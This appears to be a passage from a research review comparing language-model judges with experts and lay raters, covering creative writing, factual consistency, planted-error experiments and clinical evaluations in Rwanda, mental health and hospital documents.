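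The evidence for that is thin. The two groups judged different pairs of texts: the experts chose between a human writer's imitation of a famous author and a model's, while the crowd compared texts by two chatbots. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other also doesn't show that the groups differ. The coefficients are −0.26 for the crowd and −0.05 for the experts, and if the two scales are treated as comparable, a rough test of the difference gives a z of only about 0.8. For novelty, the estimated effect was stronger among the experts than in the crowd.

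Experts may also be a poor standard for judging awkward phrasing. The paper reports a kappa of 0.72 between writers on this question, but it uses a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at 50% however rare a verdict is. Writers marked only about 8% of expressions as non-pragmatic, so two writers marking expressions at random at that rate would agree about 85% of the time. Ordinary kappa would be only about 0.05. The paper uses its version because ordinary kappa can be misleadingly low when one verdict is rare. Even so, the writers seldom flagged the same expression, which leaves a judge no shared expert standard to learn.

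*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) offers a much firmer comparison of expert and lay readers, although it includes no model judge. Twenty-eight writers from leading creative writing programmes and three AI models wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. The same 28 writers, serving as expert readers, and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between a human and an AI excerpt without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work.

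In the first condition, the models had only instructions and examples. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT for 30 of the authors, each time on the complete works of the author it was to imitate. The table gives the odds ratios, with values above 1 favouring AI, and shows in brackets the approximate share of choices that went to the AI text. The paper gives these shares for the fine-tuned model, and the others are calculated from the odds ratios.

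| Condition and question | Readers with writing training | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, closer to the author's style | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Prompted, better writing | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Fine-tuned, closer to the author's style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| Fine-tuned, better writing | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |

Fine-tuning reversed the trained readers' preference and narrowed the gap between the two groups, from about 30 percentage points to 12 on writing quality. General readers still favoured the AI text by a wider margin than trained readers did, and the difference remained significant on both questions.

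The change seems to depend on the content of the texts. Before fine-tuning, an AI-writing detector identified 97% of the AI excerpts, and the higher the detector's confidence, the less the trained readers liked the excerpt. General readers did not mark such excerpts down. After fine-tuning, the detector identified only 3%, and the trained readers' penalty largely disappeared. Clichés accounted for part of the effect. Lay and expert verdicts can therefore move closer together without any change in the raters, because the texts no longer contain the faults that only experts mind.

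The number of serious errors in the test answers could affect any comparison between a model judge and experts. If a judge agrees with dietitians on answers that contain few serious errors, it may be able to catch such errors, or the answers may not include the ones it would miss. Training the model that writes the answers can therefore raise the judge's measured agreement with experts, and using answers from an older, weaker model can lower it.

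*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment with 131 lay judges, and examines the reasons that lay judges and experts gave. Lay judges wrote about flow, organisation and clarity, and often preferred a text because it was easier to follow. The experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure. In dietetics and mental health, lay people who wrote criteria for evaluating answers also cared most about usability and clarity.

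Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, find a similar division in the texts that readers prefer. They combined five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes in emotional tone. They then trained a separate statistical model to predict each reader's preferences, grouped readers by the features that mattered most in these models, and found two types. One type, mostly lay readers, gave weight to readability and rich language, while the other, mostly experts, gave weight to the development of themes, rhetorical variety and shifts in emotion.

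However, the lay readers and experts had rated different stories. In one dataset, lay readers compared film synopses by ordinary writers with those of a small language model, and preferred the AI text 58% of the time. In another, experts compared stories from *The New Yorker* with those of early chatbots, and preferred the AI text only 2% of the time. A reader's weights can only reflect features that varied among the stories they read, so the two types of reader may partly reflect differences between the datasets. In the dataset whose readers were literature students, readers fell into both types, which is some evidence against this. Marco and colleagues do not include a model judge, so their study shows how lay and expert taste may differ but not which of the two a judge's ratings would match.

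### Checking a text against its source

Checking factual consistency, or whether everything in a text is supported by its source, takes little specialist knowledge but a good deal of care. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) found that models agreed with experts on this task far better than crowd workers did. They sampled 160 items from each of four datasets and had four models label them, with several prompts for each. They also had three crowd workers label each of 100 items per dataset.

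The crowd workers hardly agreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.07. The two experts had a kappa of 0.49 before they discussed their disagreements and 0.85 afterwards. GPT-4's labels were quite stable from one prompt to another, with a kappa of 0.71, but this measures only consistency. The better evidence of correctness is that GPT-4 matched 83% of the labels after the experts had corrected them, up from 73% before.

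Nahum and colleagues corrected the labels in a way that favours the models. The experts looked only at items where the models' combined verdict differed from the original label, so they could catch errors that the original raters made and the models did not. If both had made the same mistake, nobody checked it, and the wrong label counted as correct.

The models were also wrong more often than a reader would expect from the headline. Across the four samples, their labels differed from the original ones on about 182 items, and the experts sided with the models on about 84 (46%). When the models' confidence was above 95%, more than two thirds of the disputed labels were human errors, so confidence can help a researcher decide which labels an expert should check first.

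The two experts were authors of the paper who knew the guidelines well, and the crowd workers had met only minimal entry requirements, so the groups were not typical experts and lay raters. More experienced crowd workers did better, though still worse than the models. The study shows that a model can be more careful than hurried crowd workers, but not that it has a professional's knowledge.

In an earlier study with a similar result, *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023), ChatGPT sorted 6,183 tweets and news articles by topic, stance and similar categories. It was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost, and its labels were more consistent than those of trained annotators.

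### Why the results point in different directions

The age of the judge explains little of this. ChatGPT was better than crowd workers at sorting tweets in 2023, and GPT-4, which was closer to lay raters in dietetics and mental health, also matched 83% of the corrected factual labels. In the empathy study, GPT-4o performed about as well as the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro. Saakyan and colleagues tested five newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the harder literary task, and all scored below 20 on non-pragmatic expressions. A newer judge may still have more knowledge of nutrition or medicine, but none of these comparisons tested that.

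The quality of the lay raters matters more, because it limits how closely a judge can appear to match them. When the kappa among crowd workers is 0.07, no judge can agree closely with any one of them, even if it shares every preference they have in common. Noise in individual ratings can hide a strong shared preference. The 516 general readers in the literary experiment agreed with one another only slightly (kappa 0.08 on the quality of prompted texts), yet as a group they clearly preferred the AI writing. In dietetics and mental health, the researchers seem to have merged ten lay raters' choices into one verdict per pair, which removes much of the noise and makes any resemblance to the judge easier to see. A study with one to three hurried crowd workers per item could miss the same resemblance.

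The raters' task also differs. GPT-4 agreed with lay raters when everyone had to say which answer was better overall, which left each judge to decide what matters. In the studies of empathy and factual consistency, the researchers had already chosen the criteria and the raters only applied them. Experts know that a dangerous recommendation outweighs a clear layout, but a judge with a fixed list of questions does not need that knowledge. So Gemini may rate empathy much as experts do and still choose between two replies as a lay person would. Kumar and colleagues did not test this, because they did not ask for an overall preference.

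A defined question is not enough to make raters agree with experts. The crowd workers in the empathy study answered the same questions as the experts and still diverged from them. GPT-5 had a definition and examples of non-pragmatic writing but mostly failed to find what the writers found. Examples in the prompt made little difference in that study and brought no systematic improvement in JUDGE-BENCH. Gemini agreed with the experts most when the answer was visible in the words of the conversation. Its kappa with them was 0.86 on whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more, where a rater can look for questions. It was 0.17 on whether the supporter dismissed the person's emotions, which takes more interpretation.

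Factual consistency is an extreme case of a task that judges can do from the material in front of them. They can check the text against its source, without the kind of outside knowledge a dietitian uses to assess a meal plan. None of the three-way comparisons here varies how much outside knowledge the judge needs while keeping the raters and answers the same, so they cannot show how much of the difference in agreement it explains. Experiments with planted errors come closer, because the researchers decide in advance what a judge has to notice.

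## Experiments with answers whose faults are known

When researchers put an error into an answer themselves, they don't need an expert to tell them which version is better. They can show a judge the sound answer and the faulty version, and count how often the judge prefers the sound one. For questions with a single correct answer, they can run a similar check on answers they haven't altered, using an answer key to identify the wrong ones. Lay raters, experts and models can all take the same test, and experts can fail it too.

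The design also helps to show whether a judge gave a bad verdict because it failed to detect a fault or because it detected the fault but gave it too little weight. Either could explain why GPT-4 passed dietary advice that dietitians considered harmful. A judge that fails to detect a fault needs more knowledge or information, while one that gives it too little weight needs different instructions.

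### Factual errors, length and grammar

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) tested people and models on 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of each answer, each about 50 or 100 words long, and the researchers corrected those that did not follow the instructions. Some versions had factual errors, and others had only spelling or grammar mistakes. In the answers about stress, the minor factual errors included a made-up meditation teacher, and the major ones included advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day.

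GPT-4, Claude-1 (an early Anthropic model) and 377 crowd workers compared every pair of versions in both orders, 5,280 comparisons in all. Twenty people whom the paper calls experts, but who are better described as educated readers, judged a sample of 200. They had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not specialists in the subjects of the questions, and they spent about two minutes on each comparison.

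The researchers turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which every version starts at 1000 and gains or loses points with each comparison. The gap between two ratings gives the share of comparisons that the higher-rated version should win, with a tie counting as half a win:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A gap of 100 points corresponds to 64% and a gap of 400 to 91%.

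| Version of the answer | Crowd | "Experts" | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| One minor factual error, long | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors, long | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, long | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

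The crowd hardly reacted to major errors. Its ratings imply that a correct long answer would beat one with several major errors only 59% of the time, compared with 83% for the educated readers, 88% for Claude-1 and 97% for GPT-4. So when the two answers were equally long and fluent, the models penalised major errors at least as heavily as the educated readers did.

The models did worse when the correct answer was short or badly written. GPT-4 rated a long answer with several minor errors above a short correct one, which implies that it would choose the flawed answer about 65% of the time. The figure is 68% for Claude-1 and 59% for the crowd. The educated readers rated the two answers about equally. GPT-4 also rated a fluent answer with several major errors above a correct but ungrammatical one, while the educated readers rated the correct one 216 points higher.

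Smaller gaps in the educated readers' ratings may be due to chance, because each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons, compared with 880 for each of the other judges. Having fewer comparisons also kept their ratings closer to 1000, so the 83% is probably an underestimate.

On individual comparisons, GPT-4's kappa was 0.11 with the crowd and 0.09 with the educated readers, but 0.51 with Claude-1. The models shared tendencies in judging that neither group of people had.

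### Noticing an error and weighing it

In a second round, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, the educated readers and GPT-4 to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. They tested GPT-4 both with one prompt per quality and with a single prompt for all three. Only differences within a column of the table are meaningful.

| Version of the answer | GPT-4, overall preference | GPT-4, accuracy alone | GPT-4, accuracy alongside the other two |
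|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 1096 | 1158 | 1146 |
| One minor factual error, long | 1415 | 1120 | 1221 |
| Several minor factual errors, long | 1206 | 993 | 1054 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 861 | 794 | 805 |

GPT-4's ratings imply that it would choose a short correct answer over a long one with several minor errors 35% of the time when judging overall quality, but 72% of the time when judging only accuracy. It could therefore recognise many of these errors, but other qualities, probably length above all, outweighed them in its overall verdict. Its written explanations also suggest this, as they show that it sometimes detected major errors in a long answer but still preferred it to a short correct one.

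The separation isn't perfect. Asking about accuracy also prompts the judge to look for errors, so GPT-4 may have detected some that it had missed before. Its assessment of other qualities could also affect its accuracy rating. When it judged all three qualities in one prompt, it rated a long answer with one minor error as more accurate than a short answer with none.

The narrower question did not help the crowd. Crowd workers rated short answers almost the same for accuracy whether they were correct (963) or had several major errors (955). They rated long correct answers well above short correct ones, at 1056, so they seem to have taken length as a sign of accuracy. Most adults can see that ten cups of coffee a day is bad advice for stress, so the workers probably read carelessly. The study therefore provides little evidence about errors that only a specialist would recognise.

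GPT-4 and the crowd both favoured long answers with several minor errors over short correct ones, but apparently for different reasons. The crowd showed little sign of noticing the errors, while GPT-4 identified at least some of them but gave them little weight. An agreement rate would not show this difference, but asking about accuracy separately largely corrected GPT-4's verdict and left the crowd's unchanged.

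Planting an error in an answer doesn't settle how much weight the error deserves. A reader could reasonably prefer a hundred useful words with one invented name to fifty correct words. In a specialised field, it still usually takes an expert to decide which errors are dangerous and which are trivial.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

In specialised fields, a judge may not know that an answer is wrong. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested this with errors that models had made on their own. Six models each answered 160 questions on business and finance and 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, giving 1,200 answers. Three analysts with finance degrees, who had a human-written solution to consult, labelled each answer as correct or incorrect. The researchers dropped the 13% of answers on which the analysts reached no clear verdict.

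Five of the six models then judged the answers. The table gives GPT-4o's kappa with the analysts, separately for questions it had answered correctly and questions it had got wrong.

| Task and question | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two answers, GPT-4o had been right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Choosing between two answers, GPT-4o had been wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
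| Grading one answer, GPT-4o had been right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Grading one answer, GPT-4o had been wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o was much worse at judging answers to questions it had got wrong, mostly because it didn't know the correct answers. Those questions are probably also harder in general, and the mix of correct and incorrect answers to them is probably different, which affects kappa. Neither difference can be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o reached kappas of 0.81 and 0.83 on the same questions when it was given the correct answers.

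The analysts had worked from the same human-written solutions as the judge, so some of the agreement comes from sharing a source. If a solution were wrong, the analysts and the judge could both repeat the mistake. The researchers had each solution to the finance questions checked at least twice, which makes such mistakes less likely.

GPT-4o judged better with its own answer as a reference when that answer was right, and worse when it was wrong. This qualifies the early result on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 made far fewer errors as a maths judge after solving the problems itself. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions, and found 15 of them wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3 because of an arithmetic slip.

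GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed as correct worked about as well as human-written references. Experts could therefore check references instead of writing them. References with errors led judges to reject correct answers, and judges sometimes did worse with them than with no reference or an unrelated one.

In an earlier experiment with short factual questions, *Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) also found that models given a reference answer could accurately judge answers to questions they had got wrong themselves.

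Grading a single answer seems to be especially difficult without a reference. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judge models gave scores that bunched near the top of the scale, which the paper attributes to most answers looking good in isolation. A second answer at least gives the judge something to compare the first with. GPT-4o's higher kappas in the comparison task are consistent with this, although that task was also easier because each pair contained exactly one correct answer.

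The judges in *No Free Labels* date from 2024, and GPT-4o answered only 68% of the finance questions correctly. Current models would probably answer more of them correctly and judge answers to them better, but they would still have the same problem with questions beyond their knowledge.

### References for open-ended answers

A reference may mislead the judge when an answer can be good in many ways, as with a meal plan or a reply to someone in distress. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what three models saw when they judged texts from public datasets in which people had marked the errors. On news summaries, a correct reference summary alone did not help the judge. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on faulty and sound items, was 0.552 with the reference and 0.565 without, where 0.5 is chance.

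The judge made fewer false complaints when it had the original article, but adding the reference summary removed 82% of that gain in precision. The judge probably treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. An expert's model answer to a nutrition question might likewise lead a judge to fault good advice that takes a different approach.

Giving the judge the article itself helps in a different way, because the article contains the facts that the summary has to match. Some errors can't be detected without such material. In one case, a user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not contain the answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

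Using a stronger judge did not make up for a missing source. On a dataset of factual claims, all three judges had a balanced accuracy below 0.59 without the source and above 0.77 with it, although the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. All three authors work for a company, Hosho, and fewer than half of the predictions they wrote down beforehand met their numerical targets. But the difference in accuracy is large, and it was measured directly against the dataset's labels.

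### Planted errors in medicine

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in the work of AI agents that look up patient records and place medical orders. Each faulty run was a copy of a run that had passed two automatic checks, with one error added, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a missing laboratory test. Six open-weight models judged the 416 faulty runs and the correct originals separately. The main measure was the share of faulty runs that a judge flagged minus the share of correct runs that it flagged, so a judge that flagged every run would score zero.

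When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs. They flagged about the same share of the faulty runs whose final answer the error had left unchanged, so the difference between the two was −0.01. Without this correction, the judges would seem to have caught more than half of these errors, but they could not have detected any, because each faulty run looked identical to its original.

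When the judges saw the agent's actions and the data from the patient records, the difference rose to 0.81 for these errors and 0.68 for the others, and the judges flagged only 7% of correct runs. Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve the overall result, and it made the judges worse at noticing misreported clinical values, perhaps because a plausible explanation made the wrong value look right.

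Tuning the judge for medicine did not help either. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma model, judged less well than the general version of the same size and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses. This is some evidence that more medical knowledge is not enough to make a better judge, but it comes from one pair of models, and the study has only nine dose errors in its most serious category. Ghafouri also assigned the levels of harm by rule, without review by clinicians.

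Planted errors can also test a rubric. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model insert one medical error at a time into answers from OpenAI's o3, leaving the rest of each answer unchanged. The errors were of 13 types, including invented studies, wrong doses and missed contraindications. They then scored the original and altered answers with the rubrics of three medical benchmarks. Many errors left the score unchanged, particularly those the rubric's writer could not have foreseen, and in one example a hundredfold overdose made no visible difference.

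A judge may recognise such an overdose but have no criterion under which to penalise it. Fixed criteria seemed to help in the last section because they spare a judge from deciding what matters, but they can also keep it from penalising an important fault that the list leaves out.

In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues scored 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers with very specific rubrics, then again without the criteria that check particular facts. Removing those criteria made the rubrics much worse at distinguishing correct answers from false ones when the errors were hardest to detect. Among these pairs, the share with tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%. Based on the paper's figures, the correct answer scored higher in about 77% of them with the full rubric and 47% with the reduced one.

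Adding criteria for known types of error improved detection, but someone has to think of each type in advance. Checking the answer's claims against retrieved sources caught some errors the rubrics missed. Both methods also flagged some of the original answers. These flags may be false alarms or may reflect real errors by o3.

Some planted errors did not deserve a lower score. Twelve reviewers, including doctors and medical students, assessed 117 of the pairs, with two reviewers per pair. They said the error would change the diagnosis or treatment in 80% of their reviews. The two reviewers agreed on only 69% of the pairs, so the seriousness of an error is partly a matter of opinion even when the error was planted.

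Tests like this one also leave out errors that no current model recognises. Here, one model planted each error, and the researchers kept it only if another model, told what to look for, confirmed it was there. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* warns that a judge may give high scores to answers with errors that its own model family systematically fails to recognise. To find such errors, professionals have to read unaltered answers.

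## Checking model judges against clinicians

Several studies in medicine and mental health have compared model judges with clinicians who read the same unaltered answers. None included lay raters, so when a judge misses a fault that clinicians notice, the studies cannot show whether lay people would miss it too. Close agreement is easier to interpret, because a judge that reliably catches the faults clinicians catch does not share any blind spot lay people may have for them.

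### Answers for health workers in Rwanda

Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, used questions that Rwandan community health workers had written to simulate requests for clinical advice. Five language models and local clinicians had answered them. Six doctors from a district hospital rated about 3,000 answers to 524 questions from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. Two doctors scored each answer separately and then discussed any scores more than one point apart. Five model judges scored the same answers using the same criteria and four examples of human scores.

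A judge matched the doctors on a criterion if its average score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 matched them on four criteria, MedGemma on three, GPT-5 on two, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, on none. (The paper's discussion section lists only one match for GPT-5.) GPT-5 was too harsh on eight criteria, and Gemini was too lenient on eight.

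Even four matches may overstate Claude's agreement with the doctors, because a judge can have the right average while giving its high scores to the wrong answers. On individual answers, the mean weighted kappa between a model and a doctor was only 0.22, compared with 0.32 between two doctors and 0.53 between two models. But the doctors' discussions had brought their scores closer together. Doctors working alone would probably have agreed less with each other, which would put the judges closer to the expert standard.

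The clearest failure concerned demographic bias, which is bias based on a patient's age, gender, ethnicity or income. The doctors found some in the answers, but the judges gave almost every answer a perfect score. If the doctors were right, all five models missed it. Researchers could correct GPT-5's general harshness by raising all its scores, but they can't use such an adjustment to separate answers that a judge scored the same.

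Combining the judges could not remove a fault they all had. The best weighted combination matched the doctors on five criteria, one more than Claude alone, but Williams and colleagues chose the weights to fit the doctors' scores for these same answers, so it would probably do worse on new answers. A plain average of the five judges matched the doctors on only one criterion.

The judges had instructions to ignore length, but most still favoured longer answers more than the doctors did. For each standard deviation of extra length, the odds of a higher score rose by 20% for the doctors and for GPT-5, by 157% for Claude and by 238% for Gemini. The doctors rated other clinicians' answers well above the models' answers, which could be because of favouritism or because the clinicians gave better advice.

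Most judges' scores were also further from the doctors' when the answers were in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language. The average distance grew by 0.24 points for MedGemma and 0.05 for Claude, but shrank by 0.13 for GPT-OSS.

Doctors received $9.17 for each answer they rated. Claude, the most expensive judge, cost about 12 cents per answer in Kinyarwanda, 75 times less. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, which describes the original collection of questions and answers, estimates that having doctors check every answer would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of their fee, if Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers each asked one question per working day. At Claude's price, the same checks would cost about $1.8 million.

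### Inflated scores and a preference for model-written text

In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) compared four model judges with three experts trained in psychiatry. They took 1,000 messages from people seeking support and collected ratings for ten replies to each, one written by a human and nine by chatbots. They named the dataset MentalAlign-70k, after the 70,000 ratings from each judge.

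The table shows the intraclass correlation, a measure of how well raters' scores agree, where 1 is perfect agreement. This version ignores any constant difference between a judge and the experts; that difference is in the last column. Ranges cover the four judges.

| Quality | Correlation with experts | Experts' average (1–5) | Judge's average minus experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 3.7 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
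| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | 4.0 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 4.0 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | 3.9 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | 4.5 | +0.03 to +0.40 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 4.5 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 4.7 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

The model judges gave higher scores than the experts on almost everything, with the largest gap on empathy. The gap on safety looks small only because the experts' average was already 4.7, so scores could not go much higher. OpenAI's o4-mini gave an average safety score of 4.97, almost nine tenths of the way from the experts' average to a perfect score.

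The low correlations for safety and relevance are harder to interpret. Badawi and colleagues averaged each chatbot's scores over the 1,000 messages before comparing them, so the correlation shows whether a judge ranks the chatbots as the experts do. The experts' average safety scores for the nine chatbots fell between 4.46 and 4.96, and even small errors can reorder chatbots that are so close. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o and o4-mini matched the experts much better on understanding than on relevance, though scores for the two were about equally spread out. The main results also don't report how well the experts agreed with one another, so they too may have rated safety inconsistently. Averages over 1,000 messages would also hide a judge's approval of a rare dangerous reply.

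Besides giving inflated scores, judges may reward the way models write. Hao, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, compared the care team's replies to 157 messages from prostate cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, with replies from a bot based on GPT-4. Clinicians graded the replies without being told who had written them. They preferred the care team's for completeness, correctness and clarity, and the bot's only for empathy.

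The clinicians agreed with one another fairly well on correctness, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81. (Alpha corrects for chance as kappa does, but can handle more than two raters.) Alpha was 0.75 for clarity, 0.63 for completeness and 0.53 for empathy. In a comment from an earlier round of grading, one clinician objected that the bot's advice about an itchy rash was generic and didn't consider what type of rash it was.

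Hao and colleagues report that four model judges preferred the bot's replies on every criterion. However, the average scores they report from GPT-4 are higher for the care team (19.45 out of 20) than for the bot (17.7), so the finding is secure only for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, each of which gave the bot almost two points more than the care team. The clinicians may also have been biased toward the care team, since they worked in the same specialty at the clinic whose replies they were grading.

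The judges agreed poorly with one another (alphas of 0.07 to 0.18), although another measure of their consistency was high. Hao and colleagues take this contrast as a sign that the judges recognise and favour text written by models. A simpler explanation is that some judges score everything higher than others do. GPT-4o's averages were more than 2.5 points above Gemini's for both the bot and the care team, and such a gap lowers alpha even if the two judges rank the replies in the same order.

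*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that judges favour model-written text. The study tested six open-weight models as judges on four sets of German hospital documents that clinicians had already rated. In one set, experts compared discharge summaries written by people with those written by a model. The experts favoured the human-written text in 85% of comparisons and the model's in 7%, with the rest tied. The judge that matched the experts best favoured the model's text in 34%.

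Reversing the order of the summaries changed between 17% and 34% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. For every judge, these changes favoured the model's text more often than the human's. A Qwen model wrote the model-written summaries, but some other judges favoured them more strongly than Qwen did, so judges' preference for their own output cannot fully explain the results. Pakull and colleagues suggest that the judges respond to a style that many models share.

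### Where judges come close to clinicians

Some of the best results come from summaries of patient records. Croxford and colleagues (2025) had a judge score such summaries with PDSQI-9, a validated instrument that covers nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of model judges in healthcare, reports that OpenAI's o3-mini reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with clinicians (95% confidence interval 0.772 to 0.854). The median difference between its scores and theirs was zero. It took 22 seconds per summary, while doctors took about ten minutes.

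*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding the judge to the panel, or replacing a clinician with it, did not significantly change the instrument's reliability. This is a better test than the correlation alone because it treats the judge as one more rater.

VeriFact, another system that Genovese and colleagues review, splits an account of a hospital stay into statements and checks each one against the patient's record. It matched the clinicians' final verdict on 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of shorter claims. Clinicians agreed with one another on 66.6% to 88.5% of statements, depending on the kind of text, although matching another individual is harder than matching a final verdict. VeriFact often marked doctors' own statements as unsupported because the doctors knew things that the record left out.

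Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested model judges for VERA-MH, a benchmark of how safely chatbots respond to suicide risk. They simulated 90 conversations. Language models played both the chatbot and the user, whose level of risk varied. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation on five aspects, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. The judges received the same detailed form as the clinicians.

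The clinicians' alpha with one another was 0.77, and GPT-4o's alpha with their majority verdict was 0.81. Comparing GPT-4o with individual clinicians is fairer. By the paper's counts, GPT-4o gave the same rating on this form as an individual clinician 82.8% of the time, about as often as two clinicians gave the same rating (83.0%).

This is one of the strongest results for a model judge, but the setting was favourable. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the mental health company behind the benchmark, and had trained on the form beforehand. Clinicians elsewhere might agree less with one another and with the judge. The conversations were also only moderately realistic. The clinicians gave the users' way of communicating a median realism rating of 3 out of 5.

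Collaco and colleagues used real conversations instead. At two Mayo Clinic sites, 112 patients had 1,285 exchanges with an assistant that answers questions about surgery and recovery. The judge decided whether each question was within the assistant's scope and whether the assistant had handled it correctly. It matched the physicians' agreed verdict 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852. The main results do not compare this with how often the physicians agreed with one another.

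The judge accepted 35 of the 357 replies that the physicians considered incorrect, about 10%, and rejected 50 of the 928 they considered correct. The judge and the assistant might have made the same mistakes because both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the judge had detailed decision rules, worked examples and approved clinical guidance beyond what the assistant had retrieved. The researchers had also refined the judge's prompt on 132 trial questions.

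A 90% catch rate may overstate the judge's ability to spot medical errors, because the physicians' "incorrect" category includes replies in which the assistant had no information to offer. A reader without medical training can recognise those replies.

Some disagreements also come from clinicians' mistakes. Genovese and colleagues describe a GPT-4o judge that flagged answers listing medicines not meant for asthma, an error human reviewers had missed.

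### Whether explicit criteria explain the difference

Genovese and colleagues conclude that model judges agree best with clinicians on concrete, observable qualities and less well on harm, empathy and relationships. Their clearest evidence comes from Diekmann and colleagues, who compared five open-weight models with experts on 1,080 answers to the public's medical questions. The models' average accuracy was 99% on grammar and 98% on whether an answer followed the scientific consensus, but only 79% on the likelihood of harm, 70% on its extent, 68% on missing content and 49% on empathy.

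Accuracy is not corrected for chance, so the comparison is less clear than it looks. The models scored 97% on bias, but if the experts seldom saw any, a judge that never reported bias would score about as well. The judges did exactly this in Rwanda, and it was their worst failure. The experts' chance-corrected agreement with each other was also modest, so the apparent difficulty with harm and empathy may come partly from the questions themselves.

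For empathy, too, the result depends heavily on the measure. In MentalAlign-70k, the judges' empathy scores correlated strongly with the experts' because both ranked the chatbots in a similar order, even though the judges scored every chatbot too high. Diekmann and colleagues instead asked for a category for each answer, and a judge that is too generous will often choose the wrong one. Agreement was intermediate for GPT-4's ratings of the relationship between counsellors and clients, which, according to Genovese and colleagues, correlated at about 0.5 with experts' ratings when the prompt gave detailed guidelines.

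Model judges can have trouble matching clinicians even on qualities that a reader can assess from the text alone, such as whether a summary is succinct. When Pakull and colleagues tested six models on summaries of medical reports, all six were further from the experts on succinctness than on any other criterion, with average errors of 1.05 to 1.40 points. On nursing summaries, the models' succinctness ratings were as close to the experts' ratings as the experts' were to one another. The clinicians' idea of a succinct summary probably depended on the document and its readers.

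These errors barely affected the usual measure of agreement. The judges' chance-corrected agreement on succinctness was above 0.9, because the measure squares the size of each disagreement. On a five-point scale, a one-point difference counts as 94% agreement. The best-matching judge could therefore overrate nearly every report summary by about 1.3 points and still appear to agree with the experts.

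When Pakull and colleagues added detailed rules for each criterion, the judges' scores moved further from the experts', by up to a quarter of a point. But the same approach helped four of the six models find more errors in patient letters. Explicit rules may work better for finding defined faults than for rating quality.

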